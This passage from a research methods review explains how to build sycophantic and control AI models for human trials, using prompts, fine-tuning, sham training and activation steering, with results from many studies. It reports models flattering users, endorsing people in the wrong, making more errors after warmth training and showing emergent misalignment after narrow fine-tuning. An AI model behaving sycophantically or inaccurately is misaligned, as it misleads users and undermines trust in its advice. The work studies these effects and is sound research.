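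If an experimenter used that prompt for the control, participants in that group would often meet a chatbot that passed over what they had confided. Any harm this did to their mood or trust would look like a benefit of sycophancy. A second prompt kept the rules about evidence but asked for proportionate warmth. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy only to 25%, but cut failures of acknowledgment to 1%. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Still, a control that leaves somewhat more sycophancy in place may better isolate its effects.

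A control can also become stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to users is partly an instance of revising an answer when new information arrives, which is useful. They found that anti-sycophancy prompts that mentioned only the user made models less likely to adopt a user's answer, but also less likely to adopt the same answer from a source described as reliable. Across four frontier models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87. In the cancelled dinner example, a stubborn control might ignore a text message in which the sister had said that any evening would do.

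The evidence on stubbornness is mixed, however. Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which the user produces good new evidence, and the judge recorded no refusal to take it into account in 16 runs. Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and brief assertions with little supporting argument, so the problem may be smaller when users explain their reasoning. Researchers can easily test for stubbornness in advance by giving the control model a decisive new fact halfway through a conversation.

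Anti-sycophancy prompts can also reduce accuracy. Shapira and colleagues tested two prompts, one reflective and one assertive, on two small open models. The reflective prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 57% to 36%. It also made Llama much less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, but explicit validation in its replies to people seeking advice rose from 88% to 97%. Larger models may lose less accuracy, and in Naveed and Fain's experiments an objective persona left general knowledge almost unchanged. But a prompt that reduces sycophancy on factual questions may not reduce it in conversations about quarrels, so experimenters should test it on the kind of conversation they plan to study.

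### One prompt is a sample of one

Prompts with the same purpose can differ in how well they work, and which works better depends on the model. When users endorsed a wrong answer in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Llama gave way 57% of the time with no special prompt, 22% with the reflective prompt and 43% with the assertive one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 51%, 48% and 44%, so the assertive prompt did slightly better.

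Pulipaka and colleagues compared three accuracy prompts on four current models. Each cell below gives the percentage of conversations with a sycophancy failure, then the percentage with a failure of acknowledgment. The two percentages come from separate sets of 100 scenarios.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant (2,000 words) | 75, 6 | 45, 6 | 29, 28 | 56, 1 |
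| Accuracy, long (1,559 words) | 10, 39 | 10, 10 | 0, 38 | 10, 26 |
| Accuracy, minimal (60 words) | 24, 40 | 18, 13 | 5, 50 | 31, 27 |
| Accuracy, warmth allowed (164 words) | 14, 32 | 21, 6 | 7, 28 | 25, 16 |

With Grok, the minimal prompt would produce a much colder control than the prompt that allowed warmth, with about the same amount of sycophancy. The minimal prompt includes an instruction to "never soften an honest conclusion to spare feelings", which encourages coldness, and another to keep replies short. It also replaced the ordinary assistant's whole prompt, including its friendly personality. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the ordinary assistant therefore reflects all of these changes.

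The UK AI Security Institute found that telling a model to rephrase the user's input as a question before responding reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A trial using this instruction should hide the rephrased question from participants or show it in both arms, because seeing their claim turned into a question might itself prompt some doubt.

The way participants word their messages also affects how sycophantic a model is. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. Requests for validation and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while a line asking for independent judgment tended to make them less so. The same pair of system prompts can therefore expose an anxious participant and a calm one to different amounts of sycophancy.

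The remedy for prompt wording is to write several prompts for each arm and treat them as a sample from all the reasonable prompts the experimenter could have written. Suppose that people's certainty has a standard deviation of 20 points, and that changing the wording of a prompt shifts an arm's average with a standard deviation of 2 points. With J wordings and n people per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is

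√[2 × (2²/J + 20²/n)].

With one wording and 400 people per arm, this is 3.2 points. Using eight wordings with the same number of people lowers it to 1.7, while raising the number of people to 40,000 with one wording lowers it only to 2.8. A conventional analysis of the one-wording trial would leave out the variation between wordings and give 1.4, because data from a single prompt per arm cannot be used to estimate how much wording matters.

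It helps to write several matched pairs of prompts, each with its own wording of the shared lines and of the line that differs between the two prompts. The experimenter then randomly assigns each participant to a pair and to one prompt within it. The analysis should estimate how much the effect varies between pairs and widen the interval to account for that variation. If the effect appears in only two of eight pairs, the experimenter should check those two closely for off-target differences.

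### Instructions fade

A system prompt comes before the first message, and its influence tends to weaken as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,200 simulated conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four language models scored the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. When the prompt appeared only at the start, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, half of them from the student.

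Repeating the full prompt at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Reminders on a fixed schedule worked about as well as those sent only when the model had visibly slipped out of its role. In the best method, another model read the latest messages and wrote a specific correction, which slowed the decline by 87%, but no method stopped the drift entirely. Playing a student with ADHD is very different from declining to say who is right in a quarrel, so these rates may not carry over, but conversation length is still relevant. Conversations in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted 7 to 20 turns.

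In a trial of sycophancy, drift is likely to affect the control arm more, because the control's prompt has to hold the model back from sycophancy, while the sycophantic prompt pushes it further in a direction it already leans. In the conversations run by Pulipaka and colleagues, only 6% of the sycophancy failures that the judge quoted came in the first reply, and about a third came in the fifth and last. The accuracy prompt made failures rarer but did not change this pattern. The simulated users kept pressing the model, though, so the increase reflects their pressure as well as the prompt's weakening effect.

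Suppose the sycophantic model takes the user's side in 80% of its replies throughout a conversation, while the control does so in 20% of first replies, rising steadily to 50% by the eighth. The difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30 and averages 45. An experimenter who tested only first replies would overestimate the average difference between the models by a third.

Shared instructions can fade as well. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example where Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, then met it again after a reminder on the fourth. If the control drifts in length and the sycophantic model does not, their responses will differ in length late in the conversation despite having the same limit. Both arms should therefore receive their full prompts again at the same points, hidden from the participant. Corrections written by a second model are harder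 to use because they differ in every conversation and become part of the treatment.

### Changes made by the vendor

Experimenters who use a model through a programming interface can write its system prompt themselves, but a consumer app adds the vendor's own instructions, which they often can't see or remove. These may resemble the ordinary-assistant prompt used by Pulipaka and colleagues, which describes a warm, witty "AI friend" that makes users feel heard. That prompt also sets a default level of detail, bans certain phrases and provides tools for searching the web and remembering past conversations. Such instructions could interfere with an experimenter's request for a plain or neutral tone. The benchmark *Syco-bench* scores models both with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface, because a score from one setting may not apply to the other.

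Vendors can also change a model while a trial is running. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was overly sycophantic. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Willison, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm and began returning to the previous version on Monday. It said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A trial that used ChatGPT as its assistant at the time could have given participants several different treatments under one name.

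Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against model changes by requesting a dated version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, throughout their studies. Experimenters should also save the version identifier with every reply and recruit for all arms at the same time, so that any change affects every arm. The effect could still differ between arms, because a new version may follow the control prompt better than the sycophantic prompt. Vendors also eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can rerun the trial with the same model. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model.

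## What does fine-tuning change besides the target trait?

Fine-tuning builds the trait into the model's weights, so the system prompt needs no instruction about stance. But the model also learns every other regular feature of the training replies, including their length, tone and their writers' habits. Training can also unintentionally make a model less accurate.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model a message x and an example reply y, then adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. A reply is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training lowers the loss

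L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the message and the reply so far. The sum treats all tokens alike. If the example replies agree with the user but also open with a greeting and run to 60 words, the model learns all three habits.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. In place of a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the trained model uses

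W + (α/r) BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank r of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal, because the whole of every reply depends on it. Its practical advantage for a trial is that both arms can run on the same frozen model with different adapters.

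Preference optimisation learns from pairs of replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The commonest version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))]).

Here y₊ is the chosen reply, y₋ the rejected one, π₀ the model before training, β a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising the bracket to 10 lowers the loss to 0.31. Training can raise the bracket by making the chosen reply more probable or the rejected one less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the bracket's two terms.

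Suppose the training message comes from the man who cancelled dinner. A pair of replies for it could be:

- **Defers:** "That sounds like a tiring day. Your sister had already cooked, so she may have felt let down. You were right to stay at home. You could offer to cook for her next week."
- **Does not defer:** "That sounds like a tiring day. Your sister had already cooked, so she may have felt let down. Who was right is an open question. You could offer to cook for her next week."

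The two replies have the same number of words, sympathy and suggestion. In supervised fine-tuning, the sycophantic arm trains on the first reply and the control arm trains on the second. In DPO, both arms train on both replies, with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels swapped between arms.

### Warm models that make more mistakes

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) is the fullest test of what else such training changes. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the full rewriting prompts.

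The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 replies. They drew equally on factual questions, creative requests, technical problems, advice, refusals and everything else. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to be warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy, then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewrites. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the data) and then levelled off, so they tested the versions saved after the second.

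Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users stated no belief and expressed no emotion, the gap was about 7 points. The difference of about 4 points comes from extra deference to the user's belief, and the rest of the gap is general inaccuracy. A trial that compared one of these warm models with its original would therefore give one group an adviser that was both friendlier and less accurate.

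Standard benchmarks would mostly have missed the warm models' rise in errors. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only lowered the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. In one test, the warm Mistral-Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for "the mix-up earlier", though there had been no earlier exchange, and then named the wrong politician.

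Any fine-tuning might have done this damage, so the researchers also trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that the damage came from training for warmth rather than from fine-tuning itself.

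The warm and cold models were trained in closely matched but not identical ways. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold text had been rewritten twice and the warm text once. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to make the cold replies concise and to keep the warm replies not much longer than the originals. They also told it to validate users' feelings in the warm replies, which may have put a little sycophancy into the training data. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets users adjust the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) only through a multiplier. They set it to 0.25 for the warm GPT-4o and 0.1 for the cold one, whose training was less stable.

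### Train both arms

Comparing a fine-tuned model with an untouched one mixes the effect of the trait with the effect of having been trained at all. Let T be the average outcome with a model trained to be sycophantic, O the outcome with the original, and S the outcome with a sham-trained copy that had just as much training but no consistent push on the trait. Then

T − O = (T − S) + (S − O).

The second bracket contains the effects of fine-tuning that don't depend on the trait. In the warmth study, for example, all the fine-tuned models learned from replies that ChatGPT had written and GPT-4o had edited, so a Llama model picked up some of another company's style. If sham training shortened replies, and this lowered people's certainty by 3 points, a 5-point effect of sycophancy would look like a 2-point effect.

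*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows how to make a sham-trained model with DPO. Pandey trained one copy of each model on 1,000 pairs that favoured correcting a mistaken user. The sham copy was trained on the same prompts for the same number of updates, but with the chosen and rejected labels randomly shuffled, so the pairs gave no consistent signal. Pandey used the sham copies to check whether training in general had disturbed the models' internal representations, and found that it hardly had. In a trial with people, a sham-trained copy could stand in for the deployed assistant. Comparing it with a copy trained against sycophancy would estimate the effect of removing the trait, and comparing it with one trained towards sycophancy would estimate the effect of adding more.

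In practice, the following should be the same for every arm:

- the starting model and the adapter settings
- the training prompts and their order
- the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate
- the writer of the replies, and the number of times that writer edited them
- the rule for deciding which saved version to use

Two arms given the same amount of training may not change to the same degree. Assistants already tend to agree with users, so the control's examples move the model further from its usual behaviour than the sycophantic examples do. Giving the control extra training steps would also shift its style further. A better way to adjust the strength of the trait training is to replace some of one arm's examples with replies that take no position on anything, which keeps the number of steps equal. Training each arm two or three times with different random seeds is also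 worthwhile, because a single run may have quirks that researchers would mistake for effects of the trait.

### Why one writer should produce both replies

Using different writers for the two arms can transmit traits that aren't visible in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced how this happened in OLMo 3, an open model with public training data (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked each model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, pushed back with phrases such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

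The preference data contained no open sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. But in much of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen replies and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training OLMo on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels, with the same prompts and replies, produced a rate of 0.6%.

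Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, in which one model wrote the chosen replies and the other wrote the rejected ones. If their sycophancy rates are s₊ and s₋ respectively, ln(s₊/s₋) accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. Supervised training on the chosen replies alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

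An experimenter who takes sycophantic replies from one model and control replies from another should therefore expect the arms to also differ in ways that aren't visible in the replies. Swapping the labels doesn't help if one model is weaker, because the control would then learn to imitate the weaker model. It is safest to have one model write a single draft and edit it into a sycophantic version and a control version, as in the pair about the cancelled dinner.

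### Training against sycophancy

Preference training tends to make models more likely to agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a bias in human labels can train a model to favour agreement over correctness, and proposes a constraint that prevents the training from increasing sycophancy. But most experimenters start with a model that has already been through preference training, so they have to reduce its sycophancy with further training.

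In an early study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on true and false claims made from labelled examples in 17 public datasets. One such claim was that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, regardless of whether it was true, and the model had to give the right answer either way. The researchers removed claims that a model could not already judge correctly on its own, because they expected it would otherwise learn to guess. They mixed the new data with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one. After fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 5 to 10 percentage points less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, but the smallest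 began to agree with them every time.

Training of this kind can make models too reluctant to accept correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models trained on data like Wei's accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time. The paper's own method searches for chains of reasoning and rewards each step that makes the right answer more certain. Models trained that way accepted 65% to 80% of corrections, resisted false claims better, and lost only a little general ability. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, but the test is easy to copy.

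Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that the side effects depend heavily on the subject matter. They used DPO to teach four small open models to keep a correct answer under pressure, then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given a reference note. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

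| Test questions | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself on evidence | Accuracy with no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | −5.7 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −7.1 |

On fact-checking, the trained model had become reluctant to accept justified corrections. Adding examples that rewarded accepting them largely fixed this. The model corrected itself slightly more often when shown evidence (up 0.9 points), and it still yielded to pressure much less often (down 26.4 points). The fix did not work in every case. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before, gave in more often on all four tests after being trained to resist pressure.

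Pandey's training pairs guard against a simpler form of overshoot, in which the model learns to always disagree. Each trivia question appears twice, once with a user who is wrong and once with a user who is right, and the chosen reply agrees with the second user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A training set about quarrels needs the same balance if the control is supposed to agree as far as the case warrants. It should include some users who were plainly wronged, with replies that tell them so.

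All of this work concerns questions with correct answers, and the benefit may not extend to personal advice. Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights that supported factual sycophancy in each of two small models. This reduced factual sycophancy and preserved general ability, but the models also changed their answers less often when they had good reason to. They found no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validation of people's conduct. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a related approach that trains only the neurons most closely linked to sycophancy. It reduced preference for sycophantic replies on several tests, though the best variant differed between two sizes of the same model.

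For quarrels, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a control needs. The model reads a user's account of a quarrel, lists the other people whom the advice could affect, and writes several candidate replies. A frozen copy of the model then judges, on behalf of the user and each of those people, whether each reply's endorsement or criticism is acceptable. Replies that everyone accepts become the chosen examples for preference training, and replies that anyone vetoes become the rejected examples. The method uses no human labels.

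| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses users whom a Reddit community judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Endorses stated intentions to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Distance from the human rate of endorsement on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The target is zero in every row, so a model trained this way would still side with many users who are in the wrong. The model kept its general ability to follow instructions. A model that blamed everybody would score perfectly on the first three rows, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also count how often a model blames people the community cleared and how often it blames both narrators of the same quarrel. Experimenters should report those two rates for any control they train.

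### Effects on unrelated behaviour

The same training sometimes made the model reply as one of the other people in the story, describing that person's hurt feelings as its own, instead of advising the user. Some of the candidate replies had come from prompting the model to take that person's perspective, so the chosen replies probably differed from the rejected ones in voice as well as in verdict. An extra round of training that used replies in an assistant's voice as the chosen ones stopped this behavior.

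Narrow fine-tuning can affect much more than the behavior it targets. The *Nature* article on warm models cites studies by Betley and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice led models to recommend illegal acts or express disturbing views on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Insecure code is more harmful training material than "you were right to stay at home", and nothing here shows that mild sycophancy training has such drastic effects. The warm models are a closer comparison, and they became less accurate on medical questions after training on rewrites that were supposed to preserve the facts.

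In a trial, the sycophantic arm is riskier. A model trained to approve of cancelled dinners may also approve when a participant mentions stopping a prescribed medicine, and no system prompt instruction limits that approval. Both arms' training data should therefore include refusals and ordinary factual questions, with identical replies in each arm. The warmth study included refusals for this reason. Stopping training early also helps, since warmth had nearly peaked after two of the ten epochs.

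In the control, the more likely problem is that the training doesn't generalise far enough. Beigi and colleagues tested a Llama model that had learned to reject false claims in a user's question. When users challenged its correct answers, it stuck to them only 8% of the time, no better than the 12% of an untrained model. Pandey found that the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) behind sycophantic agreement were still in place after training had reduced the behaviour, and suggests that some prompts could bring it back. A control trained on tidy, one-message accounts of quarrels might start agreeing again with a participant who rambles, pleads or keeps returning to the same point. Its training conversations should be as long and untidy as the ones participants will have.

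### Open weights or a vendor's service

Fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives an experimenter control over every setting in the list above. It can require little computing power. Pandey's runs took 30 to 60 minutes each on one graphics processor, and the warmth study used three to train its largest open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The experimenter can also save every version and publish the adapters.

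A vendor's fine-tuning service gives researchers access to a stronger model but less control over training. OpenAI's service adjusted all of GPT-4o's weights instead of adding an adapter, hid the underlying learning rate, and limited how many intermediate versions the researchers could save. The vendor also decides which models customers may fine-tune and for how long. To match two arms through such a service, researchers submit the same number of examples with the same settings, but they cannot see some of the training process.

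The trained pair will differ from the assistants people use today. Most of the anti-sycophancy methods described here were tested on models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which know less and write less well than leading commercial assistants. Both models in the pair share these weaknesses, so comparing them is still fair, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants. For instance, people may discount praise from a clumsy model or take more notice of disagreement from a capable one.

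Adding a third arm, in which participants talk to the currently deployed assistant, makes the gap easier to judge by showing whether the trained sycophantic model affects people about as much as the real product does. Reusing the training data on a stronger model also helps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that preference pairs built with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter model, so an experimenter can develop the data with less compute on a small model and train the final pair on the best one available.

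## Does steering a model's activations give a cleaner control?

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text, without changing the system prompt or the weights. Experimenters can adjust the size of the change, and participants cannot easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently. But a steering vector that raises or lowers sycophancy can change other traits too.

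### How a steering vector works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), called an activation, which also carries information about the text so far. This list tends to differ in a consistent way between agreeing and disagreeing replies, though no single number in it stands for agreement. A steering vector is a list of the same length that estimates this difference.

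The simplest way to obtain one is to collect many replies that show the trait and many that lack it, run them all through the model, and record the activations h at one layer. The vector is then

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it).

Features that vary at random mostly cancel out in the averages, while features that differ consistently remain. To steer the model, the experimenter adds the vector at the chosen layer during the conversation:

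h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the activation before steering, v is the steering vector, λ is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation passed to the next layer. The experimenter adds one copy of the vector when λ = 1, subtracts one when λ = −1, and leaves the model unchanged when λ = 0.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and that the average is (3, 1) for agreeing replies and (1, 2) for the others. Then v = (2, −1). If a token's activation is (2, 2), a strength of 0.5 changes it to (3, 1.5) and a strength of −0.5 changes it to (1, 2.5). The later layers then process the changed activation as usual.

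The subtraction doesn't separate sycophancy from other differences between the two sets of replies. If the agreeing replies are also warmer and shorter, the vector will contain some warmth and brevity. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) builds a gratitude vector from people's essays and notes that the vector mixes the feeling with the essays' topic and the wording of the instructions. Fan wanted that mixture, but an experimenter building a control does not. Pairs of replies that differ in only one sentence, like the fine-tuning pair about the cancelled dinner, are better material for the vector.

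Chen and colleagues automated the search for contrasting replies in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Their method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, adapted it for eight harmful traits:

1. Write pairs of prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it.
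2. Have the model answer 40 questions under both kinds of prompt, three times each.
3. Have an LLM judge score every reply for the trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each reply, and subtract one group's average from the other's.
5. Try the vector at different layers and keep the layer that expresses the trait most strongly while the replies remain coherent.

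Because the contrasting replies come from prompts, the vector can pick up the prompts' side effects. If the prompts that discourage sycophancy make the model cold as well as less agreeable, subtracting the vector will probably make it cold too.

Experimenters can also train a vector. One method adapts the preference loss used in fine-tuning, but keeps the weights frozen and learns only v:

L = −log σ(dβ[log(π(y₊|x, dv)/π(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x, dv)/π(y₋|x))]).

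Here y₊ is the reply with the trait, y₋ is the reply without it, and β and σ are the same as in the fine-tuning loss. The term π(y|x, dv) is the probability of a reply when the experimenter adds dv to the activations, where d is randomly 1 or −1. The loss falls if adding v (d = 1) favours y₊ or if subtracting v (d = −1) favours y₋, which trains a single vector to work in both directions.

### A vector for relationship-seeking

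Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector this way and used it in two trials with 3,534 people in the UK (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They studied relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. This trait differs from sycophancy, but no other work has gone as far in building a steering vector and testing it in trials with people.

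Three language models wrote the training conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. An automated grader removed the 11% that scored 7 or lower out of 10 for quality. Kirk and colleagues split longer conversations at every assistant turn and continued them from both kinds of reply, so that the vector would work whichever kind had come before. This gave 15,896 training examples. Such attention to longer conversations is unusual. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that nearly all evaluations of steering use a single message.

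The researchers trained 32 vectors at different layers of two Llama-3.1 models. They tried steering strengths (λ) from −20 to 20, but the models were stable only between about −2 and 2. Within that range, GPT-4o scored the replies for relationship-seeking and coherence. The researchers wanted a vector that raised relationship-seeking steeply as λ increased while damaging coherence as little as possible, and they chose one at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model. Middle layers generally work best because early layers process simpler features of the text and late layers are close to choosing words.

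Coherence was the only off-target property considered when selecting the layer. An experimenter building a sycophancy vector could use the same procedure to also penalise layers where the vector changes warmth, length or the number of facts.

In a calibration study that followed, 297 people rated three ready-made conversations and one live one, at steering strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5. Six scales measured the trait, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and three measured whether the text was coherent, clear and grammatical. People also ranked replies and live chatbots that differed in steering strength. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. The ratings could not have revealed a change in accuracy or agreement, because no scale measured either.

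Kirk and colleagues ran 12 benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, coding, mathematics and safety. Most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's for steering strengths (λ) between −1 and 1, but strengths of ±1.5 hurt performance more. The trials therefore used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The vector also made the model much more sycophantic. On the one benchmark of the 12 that measured sycophancy, the average score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. If the rise were linear, the two most extreme models in the trials would differ by about 34 percentage points. Any difference in how people responded to them could then be partly due to sycophancy, and the trials had no arm in which the model sought a relationship without becoming more sycophantic. A sycophancy vector might have the reverse problem and make the model act more like a friend.

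### The dose response in people

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had one session and a follow-up about a month later. The table compares models with positive λ to models with negative λ in the four-week trial. Ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | 95% interval |
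|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |

People did not find models steered in one direction noticeably less helpful than models steered in the other, which is reassuring about the method. The interval rules out average differences of more than about 2.3 points. A month of talking to relationship-seeking models also had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

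More of the trait did not always mean more of the effect. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine becomes too familiar. They fitted curves of the form

Y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³,

where a negative b₂ bends the line downwards. A trial with two strengths can estimate only a straight line, and fitting this whole curve takes at least four. If liking averaged 60 at λ = 0, 66 at 0.5 and 61 at 1, a trial with arms only at 0 and 1 would report a 1-point effect and miss the peak. The price is smaller groups: with five strengths, each had about 400 people in the four-week trial.

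Researchers can also use steering strength to place commercial assistants on the same scale. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 were, along with their own model at different strengths. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39), so the unsteered Llama was a little less relationship-seeking than a typical assistant of that year. The same procedure for sycophancy would show which λ matches the level in deployed assistants. An experimenter could then use a single underlying model to estimate the effect of removing that sycophancy.

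### Can participants talk the model out of it?

A participant who finds the control model too reserved may ask it to be more supportive. If it complies, the participant receives part of the treatment intended for the other arm. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked the model to change its style midway through a conversation, for example to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. Models steered at λ = ±1.5 shifted by less than 0.25 points on the 10-point scale, while prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

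The unsteered Llama was also easy to override, so the stability came from the vector, not the model. The main comparison was therefore between positive and negative steering strengths rather than between steered and unsteered models. This also means both sides include whatever harm steering does in general, much as sham training gives both fine-tuned arms the same exposure to training.

However, the test used strengths outside the range of the trials. At λ = 0.5 the vector pushes a third as hard, and a determined user might move the model further. An experimenter should repeat the test at the strengths that participants will meet, with requests that suit the trait, such as "just tell me I was right". Steering should also fade less than a system prompt over a long conversation, because the vector acts at every token. But the growing transcript still influences the model, and the override test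 applied at most a few turns of the kind of pressure a trial can produce.

### Separate vectors for agreement and praise

A vector that makes a model both agree and flatter suits a study of sycophancy as a whole, but an experiment that varies agreement while holding praise fixed needs a vector that changes only agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. The table gives the average change in the intended behaviour across all layers, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points.

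| Vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
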